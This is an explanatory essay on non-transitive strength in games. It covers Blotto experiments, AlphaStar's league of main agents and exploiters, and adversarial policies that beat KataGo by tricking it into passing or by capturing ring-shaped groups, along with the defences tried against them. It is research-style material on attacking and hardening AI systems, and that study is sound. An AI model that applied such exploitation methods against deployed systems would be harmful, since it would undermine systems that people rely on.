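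The number of fields affects the weaker side's expected share only up to a point. A side with 60% of its opponent's budget expects to win 29.6% of the fields when there are three and 30% when there are four or more. A side with 20% expects to win none of five fields, 9.4% of eight, and 10% of any number above ten. Adding fields helps a very weak side at first because the stronger side can no longer cover every field completely.

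The weaker side's chance of winning a majority, however, falls towards zero as the number of fields grows, even though its expected share of the fields stays the same. The stronger side can group its fields in pairs, give every pair the same number of tokens, and split each pair's tokens at random. Each field still receives anything from zero to twice the average, so an opponent with 60% of the budget still expects to win at most 30% of the fields. Because the pairs are independent, good and bad luck average out across them. On 100 fields, Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that a sum of independent results strays far from its average, puts the weaker side's chance of taking even half the fields below 2%.

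Other victory conditions can reverse this. If an attacker needs only one breach and the defender has to hold every target, more targets favour the attacker. In Paarporn and Marden's solution to the Lotto version, the defender does as well as it would in an ordinary Lotto game with the attacker's budget multiplied by the number of targets. A defender with 200 tokens and eight targets keeps out an attacker with 120 only about 10% of the time, because the attacker puts everything on one target chosen at random, while the defender has to put the same amount on all eight.

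### Students with 200 tokens and 120

*An Experimental Investigation of Colonel Blotto Games* (Chowdhury, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2011) tested this pair of budgets on 128 undergraduates at Purdue University. In each round, one player divided 200 tokens among eight boxes and the other divided 120, in steps of half a token. Players earned a fixed payment for each box they won. Everybody played 15 rounds in which whoever put more tokens in a box won it, and 15 in which a lottery decided each box, with each player's chance equal to their share of the tokens in it. In half the sessions, players kept the same opponent throughout, and in the other half they were re-paired every round.

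When the player with more tokens in a box won it, the weaker players took 29% of the boxes; the prediction was 30%. They often left boxes empty, as predicted, while the stronger players usually put something in every box. Only 0.5% of all entries exceeded the predicted maximum of 50 tokens. Under the lottery rule, the weaker players took 36% of the boxes; the prediction was 37.5%. Their budget was the same under both rules, so the element of chance in each box helped them.

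Secrecy also has no value under the lottery rule. The best plan for both players is an even split, 25 tokens per box for the stronger player and 15 for the weaker. A player who announces this plan loses nothing, because the opponent's best reply is still an even split. Even in the last five rounds, however, only 43% of the stronger players' entries and 37% of the weaker players' were exactly even.

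The close match in average winnings is weaker evidence of skilled play than it looks, because careless plans can also earn the predicted amount. Against an opponent who randomises correctly, the weaker player wins an average of 2.4 boxes with any plan that puts no more than 50 tokens in a box. The round-by-round choices were far from random. When opponents changed every round, stronger players left their number in a given box unchanged 52% of the time, and they tended to put more into boxes they had just won. When the opponent stayed the same and could learn their habits, they left the number unchanged only 18% of the time. For weaker players, the rate fell from 36% to 24%. Players seem to have understood that being predictable is dangerous mainly when an opponent can notice it.

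Players were paid by the number of boxes they won, so the experiment measured each side's share of the boxes, not how often the weaker player would have won a majority. Players also could not gain extra tokens, lose them for the next round, or move them after seeing the other side's choice.

### Seeing first and holding a reserve

If the weaker side, with 120 tokens, has to show its plan first, it wins none of the eight boxes, because a side with 200 can outbid it on every box and have tokens left over. The stronger side loses much less by showing its plan. If it puts 25 tokens in each box, an informed opponent with 120 can take four of the eight, compared with an average of 2.4 when the plan is secret.

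A stronger side may also commit some of its troops in the open, to fortifications for example, and place the rest secretly when the contest begins. Paarporn and Marden give formulas for the Lotto version of this case. For 200 tokens against 120, they yield the following shares:

| Tokens placed openly | Tokens placed secretly | Weaker side's expected share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 30% |
| 100 | 100 | 32% |
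| 180 | 20 | 42% |
| 200 | 0 | 60% |

Revealing half its force lowers the stronger side's win rate by only about two percentage points. Hiding even a tenth of the force prevents more than half of the loss that full disclosure would cause. The weaker side therefore gains a lot from knowing the plan only if it knows nearly all of it.

A reserve that can move after the attack is more powerful than those hidden tokens, which are still placed at the same moment as the opponent's. Suppose that, with nine troops against eight, the larger army openly posts (2,2,2) and keeps three troops back. If the attack is (4,4,0), the defender already holds the third field and sends all three reserves to the first, winning it by five to four. If the attack is (3,3,2), the defender sends two reserves to the first field and one to the third, and again wins two fields out of three. These are the most demanding attacks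 that eight troops can make, so the defender wins every time, even though an informed attacker with eight troops could beat any fixed plan for nine.

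## AlphaStar's league: cycles inside a population of trained agents

In StarCraft II, a real-time strategy video game, two players allocate resources in secret, as in a Blotto game, but they do so continuously for about ten minutes rather than once. Each player gathers resources, builds a base and buys a mix of military units, and sees the enemy's units only where their own are close enough. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with different units, and the designers made most units weak against certain others. DeepMind's AlphaStar project trained hundreds of agents to play this game and recorded their results against each other, so the cycles among them can be counted.

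### Why self-play goes in circles

Self-play can cycle through strategies, as it does in the disc game. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) attributes this to forgetting, in which an agent keeps beating its latest version but can no longer beat older ones.

StarCraft makes this worse because a new strategy usually fails at first. If an agent that fights well with ground units tries building aircraft, it will handle them badly and lose, so training steers it back to ground units, even if aircraft would win when played well. As agents abandon a strategy, they get worse at it, and it looks even weaker. To counter this, DeepMind used human games, as Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They first trained a network to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Later training penalised agents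 for straying far from this network, and often rewarded the main agents for following a build order taken from a human game. In a scaled-down test, an agent trained with all this human data reached an Elo rating of 1,540, while one trained without any reached 149, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0.

Fictitious self-play is an older remedy for cycling. The agent trains against all its earlier versions equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of versions converges to a Nash equilibrium if each new version is a best response to the mixture of those before it. DeepMind found the method too weak for StarCraft. The agent spent many games on old versions that it already beat nearly every time. It also met rare but strong counter-strategies so seldom that it could ignore them and still have a high average win rate.

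AlphaStar therefore chose opponents according to how much trouble they caused. In prioritised fictitious self-play, a learning agent A meets a saved opponent B with probability

f(chance that A beats B) / sum of f(chance that A beats C) over every candidate C

where f is one of two weighting functions:

- f_hard(x) = (1 − x)^p, with p a positive number, favours the opponents that A finds hardest. A larger p concentrates the games on fewer of them.
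- f_var(x) = x(1 − x) favours opponents near A's own level, since it is largest when A wins half its games.

Suppose A beats three saved players 95%, 70% and 20% of the time. The share of games that each opponent gets is then:

| A's win rate against the opponent | Equal shares | f_hard, p = 1 | f_hard, p = 2 | f_var |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 33% | 4% | under 1% | 11% |
| 70% | 33% | 26% | 12% | 50% |
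| 20% | 33% | 70% | 87% | 38% |

The default was f_hard, which pushes an agent to improve its worst results instead of its average. Vinyals and colleagues describe it as a smooth approximation to maximising the minimum win rate. With f_hard, an agent may waste games on opponents far too strong for it, so main exploiters and struggling main agents used f_var.

### Main agents and exploiters

DeepMind called the whole population the league. It contained twelve agents that were still learning, together with frozen copies of them saved along the way. The learners had three roles:

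| Role | Learners | Opponents | When it adds a copy to the league | Reset to the human-imitating network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3, one per race | The whole league | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | 3, one per race | Main agents only | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | 6, two per race | All saved players | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% chance after each copy |

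A main agent played 35% of its games in self-play against the current main agents and 50% in prioritised play against all saved players. The other 15% were against main players it had once beaten but could no longer beat, and against past main exploiters. If there were no such opponents, those games were self-play too.

Main exploiters only had to beat the current main agents. When one was winning less than 20% of its games, it spent half its time learning against easier, earlier versions of the main agents. League exploiters looked for a strategy that nobody in the league could beat. Either kind could end up with a specialist strategy that other players could exploit. Restarting them from human play gave them a chance to find a different attack. DeepMind compares exploiters to a human player's practice partners, who help by exposing the player's flaws and do not need to beat everybody themselves.

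Training ran for 44 days, with each learner playing 16,000 matches at once, and produced almost 900 saved players.

### Three million cycles and two hundred

Vinyals and colleagues searched the win rates between these players for cycles of three, in which the first player beat the second, the second beat the third and the third beat the first, each in at least 70% of games. They found around 3,000,000 cycles that included at least one exploiter and around 200 that included only main agents. More recent main agents consistently beat older main agents and older exploiters, while results between exploiters were highly non-transitive.

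The raw counts exaggerate the contrast, because there are many more trios with an exploiter in them. The table of results that *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) analyses covers 888 players. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *TStarBot-X*, deduce from the saving intervals that each main agent contributed about 86 of them, or 258 in all. On those figures:

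| | Possible trios | Cycles | Share that are cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one exploiter | about 113 million | about 3,000,000 | 2.6%, or 1 in 38 |
| Main agents only | about 2.8 million | about 200 | 0.007%, or 1 in 14,000 |

Cycles were therefore about 370 times as common in trios with an exploiter as in trios without one, not 15,000 times. This assumes that exploiters always ran to their time limit. If some reached the 70% threshold sooner, main agents made up less of the league, but even with 80 copies of each main agent, the ratio would be about 300.

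The specialist exploiters formed many cycles, while the main agents, which were the strongest all-round players, were close to transitive. This is partly because of how DeepMind trained them. A main agent trained against its predecessors, with extra games against any it could no longer beat, so training removed cycles among main agents that showed up in these games. The copies of the main agents also came from different stages of a 44-day run. In almost any game that rewards practice, a version from day 40 should beat one from day 20, which should beat one from day 5. Exploiters kept returning to the same starting point, so more of them were probably at similar levels, where differences in style can decide the result. The 70% threshold also leaves out weaker cycles, such as three agents that each beat the next 60% of the time.

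Czarnecki and colleagues, who used the same results to test the spinning-top hypothesis, trace the pattern to how the agents were trained. They say early agents look designed to lose because every later agent trained to beat them, while they never trained to defend themselves, and that the cycles appear as exploiters join the league. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding* split the table into small games with two options per side and found that one option was simply better in most of them, though a significant number were cyclic.

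Even with transitivity among the main agents, the newest one could still have an opponent that usually beat it. When a main exploiter reached its threshold, it was beating all three current main agents in more than 70% of games, although other players could beat it. Until the main agents learned to beat it, they were part of a cycle too. These exploits mostly did not last, because the main agents could train against them and the exploiters could not keep up without restarting their training.

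### Testing the league's parts

DeepMind also ran smaller leagues with some parts removed. They were limited to one map, Protoss-versus-Protoss games, and 10 billion training steps. The ratings come from matches against a fixed set of test agents.

| League | Elo of the main agent | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

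On DeepMind's scale, the 284-point gap between the first and last rows implies that the stronger agent would win about 76% of games. The population score measures how well a league does when it and a rival league each play their equilibrium mixture of members. A league that others can easily exploit scores badly, and exploiters improved this score even more than they improved the ratings.

The test probably favours exploiters somewhat, because 20 of the test agents were league exploiters from the full training run. A main agent that had practised against similar opponents therefore had an advantage. Adding exploiters also adds learners, which increases the total number of training games. Han and colleagues doubt that league exploiters themselves matter much, and conjecture that the same number of extra fictitious self-play games would have worked about as well, but they did not test this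 at AlphaStar's scale.

A comparison of four ways of choosing opponents, without exploiters, gives more direct evidence of cycling:

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against any past version |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| Prioritised fictitious self-play | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half self-play, half prioritised | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play came within 21 Elo points of the best mixture, which most leaderboards would treat as a tie. But its lowest win rate against its own past versions, averaged over training, was 25 percentage points below the mixture's. At a typical point in training, some earlier version of the self-play agent was beating it slightly more than half the time. This failure is much milder than the one in the disc game, but the Elo rating doesn't show it. Fictitious self-play could still beat old opponents but improved slowly,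 and the mixture avoided both problems.

To check whether the full league was cycling, DeepMind also calculated the Nash equilibrium among all the players saved up to each point in training. If it had been, old players would have kept returning to the equilibrium mixture because they would have beaten newer ones. Most of the probability stayed on recent players. Player 40, for example, entered the mixture when it was saved on day 20 and stayed for five days, until newer agents completely dominated it. This is good evidence that training was making progress against every strategy the league had found, but the calculation could not account for attacks that no exploiter had discovered.

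DeepMind tried to cover this gap with 17 test agents, each trained separately to follow a particular human strategy, such as an early attack with flying units. As training went on, the main agents did better against these test agents, and the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues took both trends as signs that the main agents were becoming robust. But the exploiters could also have been failing because they had become bad at finding weaknesses, and later experiments suggest this was at least partly true.

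### Anonymous games against people

AlphaStar then played on Battle.net, the official online service. A professional player had approved the limits on its speed and its view of the map. The final agents, one for each race, played 30 games each. The Protoss agent won 25, and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each. Their ratings put them in Grandmaster, the top league, and above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation network they started from was already above 84%.

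A single scale described these games quite well. Vinyals and colleagues found that AlphaStar's win rates at different rating gaps closely followed the rating model, as human win rates do. The Zerg agent's strength may have varied by opponent, since it performed like a player rated 6,500 in six games against other Zerg and 5,531 in ten games against Terran. With so few games, chance could easily explain the difference.

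Battle.net games are also a poor test for cycles. AlphaStar played on anonymous accounts and Battle.net chose its opponents, so people did not know whom they were facing and could not prepare a counter. Vinyals and colleagues say that these conditions "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play". DeepMind stopped the mid-training test early because players had begun to identify the agent after 50 games. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had beaten an early prototype, said he could still spot some weaknesses in the final version. Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, thought that AlphaStar was vulnerable to strategies it had not seen and was not yet close to world-champion level (Garisto, 2019).

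The published recordings contain some examples. Han and colleagues found a game in which a human player hid a worker unit out of AlphaStar's sight. AlphaStar ignored it and lost to an attack that combined workers with defensive structures. In 2023, Huang, Wu and colleagues reported in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* that Grandmaster players had easily beaten AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the Cannon Rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun turrets next to the enemy base in the opening minutes. They blame poor scouting, because AlphaStar seldom sent units to see what its opponent was doing. There can't be many such recordings, because the final Protoss agent lost only three of its 14 games against Protoss opponents. The recordings show that people could find weaknesses in AlphaStar's play, but not how reliably anyone could have exploited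 them.

### Smaller leagues with better exploiters

AlphaStar's method depended heavily on its scale. Han and colleagues at Tencent copied the league for Zerg-versus-Zerg games. According to a later version of *TStarBot-X* (2020), their system processed training data at a thirtieth of AlphaStar's speed. Within five days, nearly every agent in their league was building the same five types of unit. Exploiters that restarted from human play could not catch up with the main agent in the time available, so they stopped being useful opponents.

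Han and colleagues responded by making the exploiters' task easier. They trained six imitation networks on different kinds of human game, each built around a particular unit or strategy, and started some exploiters from these. Other exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter instead of resetting. One type continued from a predecessor that was winning between 20% and 50% of its games against the main agent, weak enough to have room for improvement but strong enough to be worth training further. The league then kept a much wider range of units, and the main agent beat two players from the Master league, just below Grandmaster, 5–0 and 4–1.

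A strong exploiter could also distort the main agent's play. One exploiter was winning for a time by blocking the entrance to its base with buildings and then attacking quickly with flying units. The main agent learned to build anti-aircraft defences whenever it saw a blocked entrance, even before it saw any aircraft. Those defences would be wasted against an opponent who blocked the entrance for some other reason. An agent that protects itself against one specialist may therefore become weaker against another strategy, which is one way that cycles persist even as the agent learns.

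Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, rebuilt AlphaStar's league with less computing power, for games between two Protoss players on one map, and found that its exploiters gradually lost their ability to beat the main agent. Their system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a specific human build order to follow. Some start from the main agent's current network and improve a build order that already works well for it. Others start from human play and learn build orders that the main agent carries out badly. ROA-Star also learns to predict the opponent's hidden strategy and earns a reward for scouting that improves the prediction.

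After ten days of training with equal resources, Huang and colleagues tested both main agents against every model from the two leagues:

| | Rebuilt AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Average win rate | 70% | 84% |
| Win rate against its worst opponent | 1% | 44% |

The rebuilt AlphaStar won most of its games, but one opponent beat it 99% of the time. This may reflect a difference in overall strength rather than a cycle, because the pool included ROA-Star's own models, and ROA-Star's main agent was stronger overall. The rebuilt version also had much less training than the original AlphaStar. Still, ROA-Star's exploiters stayed competitive with its main agent throughout training, while the win rates of exploiters in the rebuilt league fell. A decline in exploiters' win rates is therefore weak evidence that their target has no weaknesses left.

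Huang and colleagues also tested repeated play, which DeepMind had not. After 50 days of training, ROA-Star played 20 games against each of three Chinese professionals, Jieshi, Cyan and MacSed, ranked between 19th and 39th among the world's Protoss players. The three professionals could watch recordings of their games during breaks, and had a week between the first ten games and the last ten. ROA-Star led all three at first and would have won a best-of-five match against each. Its win rate then fell as they learned how it played and tried other strategies. It finished with 12 wins and 8 losses against Cyan, and 10 wins and 10 losses against both Jieshi and MacSed.

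Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could beat ROA-Star continually. That seems right for 20 games. But ROA-Star would have won a best-of-five match against both Jieshi and MacSed, so each must have won more than half of the remaining games to finish level at 10–10. ROA-Star also split two best-of-three matches with herO, a still better player ranked second among Protoss professionals, winning one 2–0 and losing the other 2–1.

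### League training since AlphaStar

Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, gave AI coding agents StarCraft's raw game interface and an empty file, and had them write programs that play without calling a language model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra developed its best program against the strongest built-in opponent, which has advantages that a fair player would not. That program won 59 of 60 games across all ten difficulty levels. Programs that Astra developed against a weaker level, Elite, won at most one game in six against the strongest opponent. These results seem to fit a single scale, in which programs that can beat the hardest opponent also beat the easier ones, but the built-in opponents form a ladder of increasing difficulty, and none trained to find flaws in a particular program.

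League methods have spread to other tasks. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies prioritised opponent sampling to training drones. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the learning agent raced against about 55 of its earlier versions and 20 fixed opponents with varied styles. Four agents that learned only by racing one another coordinated well among themselves, but not with unfamiliar rivals.

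How much protection this kind of training gives depends on the task. *Learning to Contest* (2026) studied six agents sharing a resource, with one trying to take more than its share. On its exploitability scale, a group with no protection scores 6. Agents trained against a single fixed adversary scored 1.90 to 2.24, while those trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored 1.20 to 1.51. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reported a less encouraging result for the fighting game Street Fighter. League training made agents more robust, but a new exploiter trained against a frozen agent eventually won more than half its games, whichever method had produced that agent.

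## Training weak programs to beat superhuman Go programs

AlphaStar never clearly surpassed the best human StarCraft players, so its weaknesses might have reflected limited skill. But the best Go programs are much stronger than any person. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016 and Ke Jie 3–0 a year later, and programs have improved a lot since. In 2022, researchers trained a program that loses to beginners but beats KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, in nearly every game.

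### The rules that matter

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once.

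A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player then scores a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty intersection that only their stones surround. White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Before scoring, human players agree which stones are dead, meaning their owner could no longer save them, and remove them. The computer rules in these experiments remove dead stones only from areas where the surrounding groups are unconditionally safe.

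### Training against a frozen KataGo

David Wu's KataGo combines a neural network with a search. The network proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the search uses both to look ahead. Visits, the number of positions the search examines before each move, measure how much KataGo searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network of mid-2022. They estimated that without search it plays like a weak professional, beyond 128 visits it surpasses every human, and at 512 visits it is more than 600 Elo above the world's top player. They got these estimates by adding up rating gaps along a chain of programs. This method assumes that strength among top programs is additive, which is one of the assumptions the attack gives reason to doubt.

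The attacker is an adversarial policy, which is trained to exploit an opponent and may play the game badly. In ordinary self-play, a network learns from the moves of both sides. The adversary instead played against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it.

When a self-play program searches, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, which makes sense because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary's search also differed in that it used KataGo's network to predict the replies. The researchers therefore needed a copy of KataGo that they could run on any position, but not access to its internal parameters. The standard version of the adversary's search ignored KataGo's own look-ahead, because simulating it fully would have multiplied the computation by KataGo's number of visits.

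An adversary that starts with random moves would lose every game to a strong opponent and learn little about how to win. Wang and colleagues therefore trained theirs first against an early, weak network from KataGo's published training history, and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning more than half its games. Once it could beat the 2022 network playing without search, they raised KataGo's search visits in steps to 131,072. For most of these steps, the adversary had to reach a 75% win rate before the next increase.

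### Winning by getting KataGo to pass

The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It takes one corner and leaves stones scattered elsewhere that KataGo could easily capture. KataGo passes as if it had already won, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Because the scattered stones are still on the board, KataGo gets no points for most of the empty area around them. In a sample of 250 games, after KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 134.5 points on average, when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86 points.

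Critics objected that the adversary was winning on a technicality, because people would have removed the scattered stones and given KataGo the win. Tony Wang agreed in a forum reply, but said that KataGo had trained under the same rules and could recognise such a loss if it searched far enough. The researchers had turned off optional settings that make KataGo pass more like a person.

That is a good answer to the charge of unfairness, but these wins are weak evidence about superhuman play. Without search, KataGo is no better than a weak professional, and a small amount of search prevents most of these losses. With a more accurate model of KataGo's replies, which takes more compute, the adversary won 88% of games when KataGo used 8 visits, but only 8% when it used 16.

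Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch barely affected KataGo's ordinary strength, but it created a new weakness. In a position called seki, whichever side moves first loses stones. The patched program often could not pass, so it had to move first and lose its stones. Another adversary learned to set up these positions and consistently beat the patched version, but lost to the original.

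### Capturing a ring of stones

When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, the new adversary found a different attack. It wins by capturing what they call a cyclic group, a group of stones that loops round and connects to itself, with some enemy stones inside. The name has nothing to do with cycles of strength, so "ring" is clearer here. One typical game went as follows:

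1. The adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10.
2. At move 20, it began a small square of stones that looked dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it mostly played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.
3. KataGo surrounded the square, and the surrounding stones joined up into a ring.
4. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside, which took more than 100 moves.
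5. At move 189, it closed off the last escape. Until then, KataGo could have saved the ring and won by a huge margin.

In such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until late in the game and often collapses one move before the capture. A player with only a few months' experience might have seen the danger. The simplest defence is to capture the stones inside the ring first, since they have few liberties.

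The adversary used 600 visits per move in all these matches against the original, unpatched KataGo:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, KataGo takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games at that level, the weak program's true win rate could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%, but is very probably above half.

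Training the adversary took 14% of the computation that Wang and colleagues estimated was used to train KataGo. A version trained with about half as much computation as the final adversary was already winning 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues later gave a higher estimate of KataGo's training computation in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), which reduces the 14% to 10%.

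More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But an adversary that trains against deeper search learns to set traps further ahead. In games against the lower-search KataGo, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after the last chance to escape, compared with 8.4 moves in games against KataGo with 10 million visits. When the researchers gave KataGo 1 billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, it still chose a losing move in all five.

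### A cycle from novices to KataGo

The adversary plays Go very poorly. Wang and colleagues put it on KGS, an online Go server, where it played more than 2,300 games in a month and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's level. A novice on the team also beat it, by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. The results form a cycle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

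A single Elo rating cannot describe the adversary's results. Its 97.3% win rate against KataGo corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. KataGo at 4,096 visits is rated around 5,120, according to figures from Tseng and colleagues, on a scale where the top human player had 3,845 in 2022. Judged only by its games against KataGo, the adversary would be rated above 5,700.

Some links in the cycle are better established than others. Part of the evidence that KataGo beats professionals is that ELF OpenGo, a weaker program, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. On KGS, the adversary was at a disadvantage because it predicted people's moves as if they were KataGo's. Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its opponents would have helped much, since the attack often failed even against other versions of KataGo. The novice also beat the adversary by large enough margins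 that the adversary could improve considerably without breaking the cycle.

### Other programs and Pelrine's wins by hand

The adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although it had trained only against KataGo and used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves. These rates are low, but even top professionals almost never beat either program. Wu checked positions with rings by hand in Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three programs misjudged them badly. The programs may differ mainly in how readily their usual style of play leads to such positions.

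Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the attack from the adversary's games and carried it out without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program that was the strongest bot on KGS at the time, and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used rings to beat more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

Pelrine even won after giving the KGS bot a nine-stone handicap, meaning the bot started with nine stones on the board. A human professional with that advantage would win virtually every game against any opponent. These wins show that the attack doesn't depend on memorised moves or subtle quirks of one network. They also show that a player who uses the attack need not be weak at the rest of the game, although the adversary is.

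### Shin Jin-seo's match with two extra stones

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 after receiving a two-stone handicap, which PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, does not mention. The two stones were worth a lead of about 17 points, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Shin had five hours per game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

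Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points (천, 2026, *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*) and the third by 11.5 (권, 2026, *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다*). In the second game, Shin chose the Flying Dagger, a long and complicated opening sequence, to fill much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. The third game had no fierce fighting in its middle phase. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) put Shin's chance of winning at the start of the third game at 99%. That figure presumably assumes computer-quality play on both sides, because Shin had already lost once with the same handicap.

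Shin won by playing well and protecting a head start, so the match measures the ordinary gap in skill. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that two stones roughly make up for KataGo's advantage over the best human at these time limits. Pelrine, by contrast, gave a KataGo program nine stones and still beat it by exploiting a particular mistake it makes. If handicaps measured strength on a single scale, Pelrine would be around eleven stones stronger than Shin, which is absurd. The programs and time limits were different, and KataGo's training has included many positions with rings since Pelrine's first wins, but those differences seem far too small to explain the gap.

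### How the network may count liberties

On the forum LessWrong, Wu proposed an explanation for that mistake. KataGo's network is convolutional, so in each layer a point on the board receives information only from its immediate neighbours. To count the liberties of a long group, the network has to pass partial totals from stone to stone over many layers. If the count from a stone's eastern neighbour is three and the stone adds one more liberty, the network passes a count of four to the west.

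This method works if the group branches like a tree. In a ring, the totals can circle back to where they started, so the network may count the same liberties two or three times and treat a group in serious danger as safe. Small rings around a single empty point cause no trouble because they are extremely common and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Wu estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1% of normal games, so training rewards the network little for learning a more complicated method.

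Wu was more than 70% confident that this account was broadly right. The account fits the fact that the errors disappear when somebody edits a position to break the ring, even if the stones inside are still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, one with a ring and one without. A few channels in the 26th layer changed sharply across the whole board. Training on rings changed the same channels, which suggests they are involved in the error, though it may begin in an earlier layer.

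### Three defences

David Wu began adding rings to KataGo's training in December 2022. About 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions that Wu had selected by hand, and this share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a version with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the updated KataGo at 4,096 visits. This training lowered its win rate against the 2022 network from 97% to 56%, so the new attack was partly specific to the new network.

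Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo's December 2023 network, after a full year of this training. One adversary used a new kind of ring and won 65% of games at 4,096 visits. Another used a "gift" attack, which doesn't involve rings. KataGo gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's dead groups then comes back to life. This attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, which is well above the superhuman threshold, but it rarely worked against much deeper search.

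KataGo's developers added positions from both attacks to its training data in February 2024. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which builds larger rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. They started from an existing adversary, and the extra training used less than 1% as much compute as KataGo's own training.

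The second defence automated this contest. Tseng and colleagues trained a copy of the 2022 KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. The defender played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

Both sides mostly kept their ability to beat older opponents instead of going in circles. With at least 16 visits, a defender could typically beat all the earlier adversaries, and adversaries could beat earlier defenders. As in AlphaStar's league, both sides improved against past opponents, but this did not protect the defender from the next adversary. The ninth adversary won 59% of games against the final defender at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

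This training still gave some protection against new adversaries. One that had never played the intermediate defenders won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The training also made the defender slightly weaker in ordinary play, and the final version lost 66% of its games against the 2022 KataGo. Stopping a known attack took much less computation than finding a new one. The defender's nine rounds took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while the adversaries' took 5,114.

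The third defence replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. If convolution causes the miscounting, this change should stop it. The new program played at roughly the level of the best humans with many visits per move. It won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger.

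The transformer program also misjudged rings. An adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, and even the original adversary won 2.5% at 512 visits. Pelrine beat it by hand at 65,536 visits and found it the easiest of the defended programs to attack. Convolution therefore can't be the whole explanation, although Tseng and colleagues note that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suspect self-play is responsible, because a program that plays only itself may never explore the positions that would expose a mistake both sides make. The rarity of rings, which is part of Wu's account, could still matter with either type of network.

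The table shows the main ring attack against each program. The last column gives the adversary's total training computation as a share of its target's:

| Target | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins at 65,536 visits | Adversary's computation |
|---|---|---|---|
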